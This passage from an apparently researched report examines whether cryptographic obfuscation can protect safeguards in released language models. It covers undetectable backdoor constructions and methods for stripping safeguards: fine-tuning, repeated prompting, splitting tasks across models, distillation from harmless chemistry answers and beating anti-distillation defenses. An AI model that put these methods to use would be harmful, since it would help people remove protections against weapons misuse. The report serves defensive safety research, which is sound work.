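Barak and colleagues combine the two programs into one by adding an input bit $b$ that selects between them. The combined program $F(b,x)$ runs $C$ on $x$ if $b=0$ and $D$ on $x$ if $b=1$. An attacker who has an obfuscated copy of $F$ can set $b$ to 0 to get a working copy of $C$ and to 1 to get one of $D$, then run $D$ on $C$. No obfuscator can prevent this without changing the program's outputs.

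This proves impossibility for programs that accept inputs of any length. The proof is harder for circuits, because a circuit's input has a fixed length. The part that acts as $C$ is as large as the whole scrambled circuit, so it does not fit into the input of the part that acts as $D$.

Barak and colleagues therefore redesign $D$ so that an attacker can feed it the other circuit, $C$, one gate at a time. The new $D$ gives out the bits of $\alpha$ in encrypted form. It also returns the encrypted output of a gate when given the gate's type and two encrypted input bits, and it outputs $\alpha$ when given encrypted bits that decrypt to $\beta$. The attacker reads the gates of $C$ from the code, uses $D$ to evaluate them in order on the encrypted $\alpha$, and submits the result. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020)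 explains that someone with only black-box access cannot do this because they cannot divide the program into gates.

The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though most of cryptography assumes it. Barak and colleagues don't need this assumption to rule out efficient obfuscators for all circuits. If such an obfuscator existed, it could be used to build a one-way function, and the proof would then show that the obfuscator cannot exist.

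Several ways around the theorem also fail. Barak and colleagues construct programs whose entire original source code can be recovered from any working copy, so even an obfuscator with unlimited time could not hide them. Letting the obfuscator make rare mistakes does not help. If factoring large numbers is hard, restricting the method to shallow circuits made of threshold gates does not help either. A threshold gate is a simple artificial neuron that outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. Alagic and colleagues show that turning the program into a quantum state also fails if the learning-with-errors problem is hard for quantum computers.

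### From "not every program" to a particular model

The theorem shows that some programs have no virtual black-box obfuscation. Since neurons can imitate logic gates, someone could build one of these programs into a neural network, so no method can provide this kind of obfuscation for all neural networks. The theorem does not show that any particular trained network is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and recommend looking for useful classes of programs that can be obfuscated.

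Researchers have found a few kinds of functions that can be obfuscated. Alagic and colleagues mention point functions, which respond to a single secret input as a password check does, and compute-and-compare functions, which run a computation on the input and compare the result with a secret value. Both give the same answer for almost every input, and nobody can find an exception without the secret. These results do not carry over to a refusal mechanism, which has to respond to a wide range of harmful requests that anyone can write.

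Functions at the other extreme are simple enough to reconstruct exactly from queries. Barak and colleagues point out that these are trivial to obfuscate, because the developer can publish the version a learner would reconstruct anyway. A large language model presumably falls between the two extremes. Distillation can imitate it but doesn't recover it exactly, and no theorem seems to settle whether it can be obfuscated.

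A developer might also try to conceal only which weights produce refusals. This is a much smaller task than virtual black-box obfuscation, which has to conceal every yes-or-no fact that queries do not reveal, and the theorem does not rule it out for an ordinary model. It might not protect the safeguard, however, because fine-tuning removes refusals without anyone having to locate those weights.

### When the attacker also has a related model

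Under the original definition, the attacker has only the scrambled program. Attackers of open-weight models often also have a public reference model, and most of the matching attacks described earlier depended on one. Goldwasser and Kalai studied this kind of extra knowledge in 2005. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) strengthened their results.

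In the extended definition, the attacker and the simulator both receive an extra string $z$, called the auxiliary input. The attacker's output $A(O(C),z)$ must be indistinguishable from the simulator's output $S^C(z)$. Auxiliary input is "dependent" if it may be related to the secret program, and "independent" if it may be related only to the public family from which the developer drew that program at random.

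Bitansky and colleagues prove that obfuscation fails under both versions for every family of programs with high pseudo-entropy. Roughly, a family has high pseudo-entropy if, on some set of inputs, its outputs look as unpredictable as random data that no small program could store. Pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, have this property, as do many encryption and digital signature programs.

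Suppose a scrambled program is one million bits long and gives one unpredictable bit on each of two million inputs. For the dependent case, let $z$ be a locked message that can be opened only with a program of at most one million bits that gives the right answers on all those inputs. Someone with black-box access can collect the two million answers but cannot find a program small enough to reproduce them. Someone with the scrambled program already has one, so they can open the message. The proof assumes that this kind of lock, called witness encryption, exists.

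In the independent case, $z$ is a scrambled program that takes any small program, runs it on the chosen inputs and returns a code computed from the answers. Someone with only black-box access has no suitable program to give it. This proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker guarantee described below, exists.

A public reference model counts as auxiliary input under these definitions, because the string $z$ can be anything of polynomial length, including the weights of a base model. This input is dependent because the developer made the released model from that base. The theorems show that certain specially built strings are enough to defeat obfuscation, but they do not show that a base model is. Nobody seems to have shown that language models have the pseudo-entropy the proofs require.

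The definitions matter here mainly because a security proof without auxiliary input does not cover a model that has public relatives. Even the right kind of auxiliary input can be hard to specify. Alagic and colleagues note that known methods protect point functions when the attacker's extra information depends on the secret in limited ways, but they prove that protecting point functions that output several bits is impossible when the dependence is slightly stronger. Because the simulator also receives $z$, an obfuscator does not have to hide anything that the base model already reveals. If the base model answers harmful requests, obfuscating the chat version does not stop it from doing so.

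### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. Take two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ that have the same size $k$ and compute the same function. An indistinguishability obfuscator must make their scrambled forms impossible to tell apart, so that for every efficient attacker

$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C_1))=1]-\Pr[A(O(C_2))=1]\Big|\;\le\;\mu(k).$$

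For example, "$x$ and ($y$ or $z$)" always gives the same answer as "($x$ and $y$) or ($x$ and $z$)". Once the developer pads the shorter circuit with an idle gate, nobody should be able to tell which of the two the developer obfuscated.

With unlimited computing time, this is easy. The obfuscator goes through all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original. Both versions of the example produce the same circuit, so no trace of the original form remains. For circuits of any useful size, the search would take too long to be practical.

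Garg and colleagues proposed the first efficient candidate for all circuits in 2013. It and its successors relied on new mathematical assumptions made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based only on assumptions with a long history. There are four:

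- **Learning with errors.** Given a random matrix $A$ and the vector $sA+e$, where $s$ is secret and every entry of $e$ is small, nobody can tell the vector from a random one.
- **Learning parity with noise.** The same holds when most entries of $e$ are zero and the rest can be any size.
- **Simple pseudorandom generators.** Some function stretches a short random string into a longer random-looking one, with each output bit depending on only a fixed number of input bits.
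- **A Diffie-Hellman assumption.** In two groups linked by a special kind of multiplication called a bilinear map, someone who sees $g^x$ and $g^y$ cannot tell $g^{xy}$ from a random element.

Earlier work had shown that three of these would suffice together with one missing part, a special generator whose output is a quadratic formula in the secret part of its seed. Jain and colleagues built this part from the parity assumption. They hide the seed $\sigma$ of an ordinary generator by publishing $A$ and

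$$b = sA+e+\sigma.$$

Subtracting $sA$ leaves $\sigma+e$, which equals the seed except in the few positions where $e$ is nonzero. Running the generator on this slightly damaged seed gives mostly correct output, and information prepared in advance corrects the rest.

The proof requires these problems to stay hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time. Lin (2021) reduced the four assumptions to three in a talk with the same title, on joint work with Jain and Sahai. A large quantum computer would break the Diffie-Hellman assumption. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to withstand quantum attackers, but the newest again relies partly on a newly invented problem.

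### The best hiding that any method can offer

Indistinguishability obfuscation sounds narrow, but it conceals as much as any other method could. Suppose $O'$ is some other scheme that preserves a program's function, such as a secret reordering. The developer pads $C$ to the size of $O'(C)$ and applies an indistinguishability obfuscator $O$. Since the padded $C$ and $O'(C)$ have the same size and function,

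$$O(\text{padded } C)\quad\text{and}\quad O\big(O'(C)\big)$$

are indistinguishable. But anyone who has $O'(C)$ can apply $O$ to it themselves. Whatever the left-hand program reveals, they could therefore have learned from $O'(C)$ already. Bitansky and colleagues credit Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) with the name for this property, best-possible obfuscation.

Even the best possible obfuscator may hide very little. It hides nothing important about the contrived programs in the impossibility proof, because their source code can be recovered from any working copy.

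Obfuscation can also work against a developer who wants to trace leaks. Barak and colleagues show that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would remove any watermark that leaves a program's answers exactly unchanged, because the marked and unmarked versions would become indistinguishable. Reordering a model's neurons to erase a label encoded in their order, as described in the previous section, is a simple example. A watermark that slightly changes the answers could survive.

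### What this would give a model release

Indistinguishability obfuscation would stop the key-recovering attacker. If a developer reordered the neurons or rescaled the attention matrices before obfuscating, nobody could find out which version was obfuscated. But this guarantee applies only if the two versions give exactly the same output on every input. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds each result, so even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A developer would need whole-number arithmetic or some other way to remove these differences.

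Removing a safeguard does not require the key, and the guarantee does little to prevent it. The guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function, and a model that refuses computes a different function from one that complies. Barak and colleagues also define a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, which does cover programs that compute different functions. It requires that anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart could also find an input on which they disagree. For a refusing and a complying model, any harmful request that only one of them refuses is such an input, so the stronger notion adds no protection.

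Indistinguishability obfuscation also does not guarantee that the refusal mechanism is mixed in with the rest of the model. For example, the unlimited-time obfuscator outputs the first suitable circuit in its list, and that circuit could consist of a part that writes an answer followed by a separate part that blocks harmful ones. An attacker could then remove the second part, even though the obfuscator had fully satisfied the definition. A practical obfuscator would probably mix the parts much more thoroughly, but the definition does not require it to. The definition also does not limit what people can build around the obfuscated program or attach to it.

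### What it would cost to run

No one seems to have applied indistinguishability obfuscation to a language model, and the best recent evidence on its computational overhead comes from a different field. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, designed a signature scheme that needs obfuscation to be secure. They implemented it without obfuscation because, they write, provably secure, quantum-resistant obfuscation "remains largely impractical". They considered it impractical even though, in the best construction they cite, the size of the obfuscated circuit grows quasilinearly, or only slightly faster than in proportion to the size of the original.

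The definitions require only polynomial overhead, which can be far worse. Xu and colleagues criticized this requirement in 2017 as too weak to produce anything usable. A language model with 8 billion weights performs about 8 billion multiplications and additions per token. If each takes about a thousand gates, the circuit for one token has roughly 8 trillion gates. Listing them, with the two inputs of each, takes nearly 90 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. An obfuscator that squared the number of gates would satisfy the definition, but a machine evaluating $10^{15}$ gates per second would need about 2,000 years for each token.

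Quasilinear growth would add much less overhead. Multiplying the size by its logarithm gives the same circuit about 340 trillion gates, or a third of a second per token on that machine. But this estimate omits constant factors and the dependence on the security level, which can be very large.

The output would also be a circuit of gates rather than a neural network, so it would have no weights for ordinary fine-tuning to adjust. This would block the usual attack, but it would also prevent honest users from fine-tuning the model, storing it at lower precision or studying its activations. They could still run it and build other software around it, much as they could with a model locked in protected hardware, but without special chips.

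### Hiding a behavior inside a learned function

Cryptography can still make a behavior hard to detect in a function whose full description is public. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this for backdoors, hidden changes that make a model behave differently on a special input called the trigger.

They define a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ with yes-or-no answers. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ that gives the opposite answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received. Both functions must come from an agreed class,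 such as decision trees or circuits below a certain size.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender's winning method resembles distillation. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs using the function they received, fits a new function to those labels, and checks whether it gives the same answer on the suspicious input. They repeat this several times and take a majority vote. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, most samples miss it. The method can take exponential time, but an efficient version works for any class that a computer can learn efficiently.

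For circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker starts from a pseudorandom function with key $K$. They can "puncture" this key at $x^*$, which produces a new key that works on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer on $x^*$. The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

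| Program | Key it contains | Answer on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | full key | correct |
| $\tilde f$ | punctured key | correct, written into the code |
| $f^*$ | punctured key | reversed, written into the code |

The programs $f$ and $\tilde f$ give the same output on every input, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. $\tilde f$ and $f^*$ differ only in one stored bit, and the punctured key doesn't reveal whether that bit is correct. The trigger was drawn at random, so it looks like any other input. The defender therefore cannot tell the original function from the backdoored one, even with the full code and the trigger.

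Some kinds of functions do not allow such hiding. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a rare exception usually needs an unusually long series. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can catch the backdoor just by counting the questions used to reach an answer for the suspicious input.

For safeguards the roles are reversed, because the developer wants to hide a mechanism and the downloader wants to remove it. The construction changes the answer on one of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit inputs, whereas a refusal mechanism has to act on a great many. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, although trained networks may well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

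A mechanism can be hidden and still be removable. Christiano and colleagues describe 2022 work in which Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir planted backdoors in models. Some could not feasibly be detected by querying the model, and others stayed hidden even from someone with its full description. The same team showed that if a model's behavior satisfies a smoothness condition, a defender can modify the model to disable the backdoor without finding it.

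## What could an attacker still do with a perfectly obfuscated model?

Suppose cryptographers overcome these difficulties, and a developer can release a language model as a program whose code reveals nothing beyond its answers. Attackers could no longer fine-tune the model, suppress a refusal direction or match it to a related public model. But they could still run it, so black-box attacks, which need only inputs and outputs, would still work.

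The benefit of obfuscation depends on how much more an attacker can do with the weights than without them. When Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM, editing the weights worked on 73 to 96 percent of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark, while a simple prompting trick worked on 6 to 10 percent. However, they allowed many more tries per request with editing than with prompting.

Unlearning might benefit even more from perfect obfuscation. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied unlearning methods to a small model to keep it from giving facts about 20 authors, then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same people. After unlearning with a method called RMU, the model scored 0.032 out of 1 for reproducing the answers, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.257. The paper also describes two models that give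 identical answers, although one learns forbidden material faster. That difference would not matter under perfect obfuscation, because the attacker would have no weights to train.

### A served model without the server

Someone who downloads the obfuscated program has much the same access as a customer of a hosted model, but the developer has far less control.

| | Model on the developer's servers | Perfectly obfuscated download |
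|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Quotas and prices set a limit | Only the attacker's hardware sets a limit |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns across queries and accounts | Nobody else sees the queries |
| Penalties | The developer can suspend an account | There is no account |
| Input and output filters | The developer can add and update them | The developer can build them in, but only before release |
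| Later flaws | The developer can patch them | Every existing copy keeps them |

The row on filters shows an advantage over an ordinary open-weight release, whose users can switch filters off. If the developer obfuscates the model and its filters together as one program, nobody can separate them. The developer can also choose what the program accepts and returns. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic stopped letting users write the beginning of a reply, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that many companies now restrict access to token probabilities. An obfuscated program could leave out both features from the start. However, its filters would have to judge each conversation without information from earlier ones, because the user can always restart the program from a fresh copy.

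Server-side controls are far from perfect, but hosting a model lets its developer respond to attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI News quotes the company as saying that a new account replaces each one it bans. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, could not extract the hidden reasoning of Google's Gemini models because a patch had already blocked the method, which still worked on two other companies' models. They also cite a report that blocks on cybersecurity questions stopped a rival from copying Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills.

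### Prompting and searching

Prompting mainly threatens refusal training, because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning remain brittle against manipulated prompts. Filtering the training data leaves less dangerous knowledge for a prompt to bring out, as does unlearning if it removes the knowledge or suppresses it beyond the reach of any prompt. But an attacker who finds the missing information elsewhere can paste it into the prompt, and the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models used information supplied this way.

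Unlimited queries also make rare failures matter. If a harmful request succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With $p$ at 0.1 percent, a thousand tries give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99 percent. A hosting company might notice thousands of similar requests, but nobody would if the attacker ran the model offline. The developer could make the program derive its random choices from the prompt and a hidden key, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The attacker would then have to reword the request each time.

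Searching helps only if the attacker can recognize a good answer. An attacker can easily see that a model has stopped refusing, but it is much harder to tell whether technical instructions are correct. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic graders on chemical procedures with planted mistakes. A grader that counted keywords caught 10.5 percent of the mistakes, and the paper's improved grader caught 50.9 percent. The difficulty of checking answers limits what an attacker can get from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. If the model has to guess ten details with four options each, about one answer in a million is right, and the attacker may not know which.

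### Combining the model with another one

An attacker can also divide a task between models. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt split malicious tasks into parts and gave each part to the model best suited to it. A strong model with safeguards can handle difficult parts that look harmless, and a weaker model without safeguards can do the rest. Together, the models completed tasks that neither could complete alone.

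This gets around refusals and built-in filters because the strong model never receives a request it would refuse. Filtering the strong model's training data helps only if the other model also lacks the removed knowledge.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that steer a model's text by mixing its token probabilities with those of other models. If the obfuscated program returns these probabilities, an attacker could presumably use an unrestricted model to steer it in this way, so the developer has a good reason to leave them out.

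### Distilling the model

An attacker could still distill the model. Distillation treats the original as a black box, as LawAI notes in a commentary on whether it counts as theft, so obfuscation does not prevent it, just as PaRaMS could not stop a free-rider from distilling a protected image classifier. The copy is an ordinary network that its owner can fine-tune. It need not inherit any safeguards, because the attacker can leave refusals out of the training data. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that illicitly distilled models "are unlikely to retain those safeguards".

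The attacker does not even need harmful answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues collected about 5,000 harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model from 2024, and used them to train open models that other people had already altered to stop refusing. They then tested the results on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. For a score $m$, they measured the share of the performance gap that training recovered:

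$$\frac{m(\text{trained open model})-m(\text{original open model})}{m(\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unrestricted})-m(\text{original open model})}.$$

On average, training closed 38.8 percent of the gap between the original and the stronger model for Llama 3.3 70B, and 24.7 percent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. If the original scored 1 and the stronger model 3, a trained model that scored 1.8 would have closed 40 percent of the gap. Training on textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, helped little or made the model worse. When trained on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, Llama 3.3 70B closed 71.1 percent of the same gap.

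A language model graded these answers, and its preferences matched those of human experts 88 percent of the time. The percentages compare models with each other, so they do not show how likely anyone is to succeed in making a weapon.

Safeguards on the original model still helped. In a separate comparison, training on harmful answers recovered 50.9 percent of the gap, while training on harmless ones recovered 33.7 percent. The subject of the answers also mattered a lot. Training on answers about biology recovered only 16.9 percent, and training on answers about a more distant branch of chemistry recovered 11.2 percent.

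These results complicate the case for filtering. If a developer removes weapons material but keeps the surrounding science, the model's harmless answers may still improve someone else's model. Nobody seems to have tested this with a filtered teacher (the model that supplies the answers). To prevent such improvement, the developer might have to remove much of a useful scientific field.

Distillation poses less of a threat to unlearning. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not acquire knowledge that those outputs don't convey. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this as a defense, distilling unlearned models into randomly initialized ones so that the unlearning lasts. An attacker who did the same to an obfuscated, unlearned model would also get a copy without the suppressed knowledge.

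### Making a model hard to distill

Several teams have tried to make a model's answers useful to people but of little use for training a student model. The best-known method, *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Kolter and colleagues, 2025), shifts the teacher model's token probabilities during generation away from text that would help a student, using a small stand-in student to estimate which text would help.

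Allouah and colleagues analyze this as a game. Let $v(x,y)$ measure how much a student gains from answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the undefended teacher's probabilities. The best defense that stays close to the original has the form

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The student's best response is to weight each released answer by $e^{\eta v(x,y)}$, where $\eta$ controls how selective the student is. If both sides use the same $v$ and $\eta=\lambda$, the two factors cancel, and the student in effect trains on the undefended teacher's answers. In practice the attacker has to estimate $v$ and collect enough answers to include the rare, useful ones. Unlimited queries make the collecting easier.

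The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. "Product of experts" is the team's own defense, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model.

| Defense | Teacher's accuracy | Student, ordinary training | Student, weighted training | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 times |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times |
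| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times |

Weighting the answers undoes most of the protection without further queries. Libon and colleagues found that asking for more answers also works. At the three mildest settings of antidistillation sampling, making twice as many queries as prompts almost restored the student's normal accuracy. A provider could respond with a tighter quota, but that would also affect honest users, who need extra tries because the defense makes the teacher wrong more often. A provider can't limit queries to an obfuscated model that people have downloaded.

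Further training can also remove the effect. Javaheri and colleagues followed distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Students trained on mildly altered answers then caught up with those trained on normal ones. The effect lasted only at the strongest setting, which had cut the teacher's own performance by 86 percent. These students had only half a billion parameters.

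Some defenses against distillation depend on a server. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a method that changes the teacher's style only for users whom the host has flagged as malicious, for example by making the reasoning take a wrong path before it reaches the right answer. An offline program cannot reliably identify who is using it, so it would have to give everyone the altered answers. The method also fails if the attacker uses a 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite the answers before training on them.

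Other anti-distillation defenses could be built into the obfuscated program. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) trains the defense into a small adapter on the teacher model. A user could delete this adapter from an ordinary open-weight model but not from an obfuscated one. The paper warns that such defenses can spoil the reasoning users see even when the final answers stay correct.

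Other methods alter the reasoning after the teacher has generated it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) aims to lower the student's accuracy a lot and the teacher's very little, but Allouah and colleagues found that this rewriting can make the reasoning significantly worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changes that are harder to spot and filter out, and reports that they weakened students on several datasets while the reasoning stayed coherent. But Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defense applied to single answers can work, because the same proof steps that help a mathematician also help a distiller. They are more hopeful about defenses that examine many related queries together, which only a company hosting the model can do. Nearly all of this research measures mathematics and other ordinary skills, so it gives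 little evidence about whether these defenses can keep dangerous knowledge from a student.

### Can the attacker afford it, and could the model resist?

Copying a leading model's general abilities through distillation may be too expensive for most attackers. According to MeriTalk, US agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions. Copying a narrow skill takes far less data. The chemistry experiment used 5,000 exchanges, with answers totaling 9.7 million tokens. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported are about 3,200 times as many.

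A slow program would make the attack take longer. At a third of a second per token, the optimistic estimate for an obfuscated 8-billion-weight model, one very fast machine would need about five weeks to generate 9.7 million tokens. Several machines could share the work, and one group could publish the resulting model. A program slow enough to prevent this would also be nearly useless to honest users.

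Even a successful attacker may end up with a weaker model. In the main chemistry experiment, about 60 percent of the gap remained. If a model is far ahead of its open competitors, obfuscation could therefore keep an attacker from getting its full abilities, which they would have gotten by fine-tuning the weights. But Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that if the original is far above some dangerous level of ability, even a partial copy may reach that level.

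Better black-box defenses would make obfuscation more valuable, because attackers would gain less from querying the model. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite a filtered demonstration system that people spent thousands of hours trying to break, with few general successes. A developer could build such filters into an obfuscated program, but they would have to withstand every method that attackers invent after the release.

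But better filters may not stop distillation through harmless answers. The same demonstration system refused 99.92 percent of the team's harmless chemistry questions, so the team asked harmless questions about other subjects that draw on chemistry. A student model trained on 4,035 of the answers recovered 49.0 percent of the gap, compared with 47.2 percent for a student trained on chemistry answers from an unfiltered model.

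## How should a scheme be tested, and what does it cost honest users?

Several schemes in the earlier sections did well in their designers' experiments but failed when someone else attacked them. ArrowCloak, which hid the directions of a model's weights behind a secret vector, lasted about a year. Readers of a new claim therefore need to judge the test as well as the result. They also need to ask how the scheme hinders people who don't intend to remove safeguards, since many such people download open weights to modify the model.

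### How weak tests have misled researchers

Researchers who study deceptive images ran into this problem first. Attackers usually find such images by following a network's gradient, and some defenses spoiled the gradient without making the network harder to fool. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this "obfuscated gradients" and showed that attackers could get around such defenses, for example by averaging over a defense's random choices. Rosati and colleagues cite that result when they reject noisy gradients as a protection for open weights. In the same paper they suggest adding gradient obfuscation to SpecDef, their rescaling method, to make it harder to undo, but this would probably add little, given how attackers have gotten around gradient obfuscation before.

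In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in the tests of RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's designers had fed the attacker's data to the model in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run nearly matched the same attack on an unprotected model. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. TAR's designers had reported scores on WMDP biology questions near chance (25 percent) after two of the attacks and about 45 percent after the third. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the highest-scoring run passed 60 percent for all three.

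TAR's protection seems to have depended on how the attacker began fine-tuning. The gradients were very large during the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. When they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps and lowered it afterwards, the attack worked reliably. Training on harmless biology text also restored much of the knowledge TAR was meant to remove, so TAR had probably hidden that knowledge instead of deleting it.

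How researchers measure and report results can also mislead. An early TAR model scored about 25 percent when researchers checked only which answer letter it ranked highest. Before any attack, the same model scored above 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies. TAR's headline figure was also an average over 28 attacks. The only two that used low-rank adapters both broke the defense but hardly affected the average.

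Attackers can also train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues examined the designs of fifteen defenses and concluded that each one is designed for a limited attacker, such as one who takes a few simulated steps or moves the weights only a short distance. The developer has to choose that limit before release, and the attacker then decides how much to train. Zloczower and colleagues therefore plotted harmfulness against the amount of training. They cite advice from research on deceptive images that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

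### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such tests comparable. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had a published defense. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing any weights.

For each pair of model and attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings. It kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

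Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. Combining harmful training examples with a jailbreak prompt was usually the most effective method, averaging 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 when it used adapters, so an attacker gains little from a more sophisticated method. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable, scoring between 0.86 and 0.93.

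The limit on lost ability greatly changed the results. When the team searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without that limit, full fine-tuning cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent. A model in that state may agree to everything but be of little use. Defenses can do similar damage. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 45 to about 18 percent before any attack.

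Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful examples in the data. When they tuned a defense called Booster against it, harmfulness after the attack on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor the other defense they tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model, so how effective Booster appears depends on how strong an attack the tester chooses.

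None of TamperBench's nine attacks starts by reversing a transformation of the weights, so it doesn't fully test schemes that change the weights' form. A strong setting of SpecDef might do very well against all eight fine-tuning attacks, even though an attacker can easily undo its transformation. The experiments also covered only models trained to refuse, not models that lack dangerous knowledge.

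### What a recovery-time certificate would promise

A benchmark shows only how a model fares against the attacks it includes. In their October 2026 paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues define what a guarantee would have to look like. They first describe an attack $A$ completely, including which weights it trains, which optimizer it uses, how large its steps are and how it samples data. The recovery time is the first step at which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level $\epsilon$:

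$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;A)=\min\{\,t:\ \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. A certificate is a lower bound on this time that the developer can work out from the released weights:

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\;\le\;\inf_{A\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;A).$$

Here $\gamma(\theta)$ is a measured property of the weights, $B$ converts it to a number of steps, and $\mathfrak{A}$ is the family of attacks that the certificate covers. The bound must hold for every release and every attack dataset in a stated class. It applies only to attacks in $\mathfrak{A}$, even if there is just one, and can be no higher than the recovery time of the fastest attack in the family.

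The two-weight network from the section on rescaling shows how much this matters. The attacker wants to raise its output from 1 to 2, and the table gives the number of gradient steps until the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

| Released form | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 | Highest bound that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 6 | 64 | 6 |
| $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ | never | 1 | 1 |

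A developer who tested only the larger step size could truthfully report that the attack never succeeds on the rescaled network. Adding one more step size to the family of attacks reduces the bound for that network to one step. If the family also lets the attacker rescale the weights first, the bound for the original network falls to one step as well, because the attacker can convert it into the rescaled network.

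Rosati and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a certificate relies on a property that function-preserving changes do not affect, its bound cannot exceed the shortest recovery time among the versions of the model that such changes can produce.

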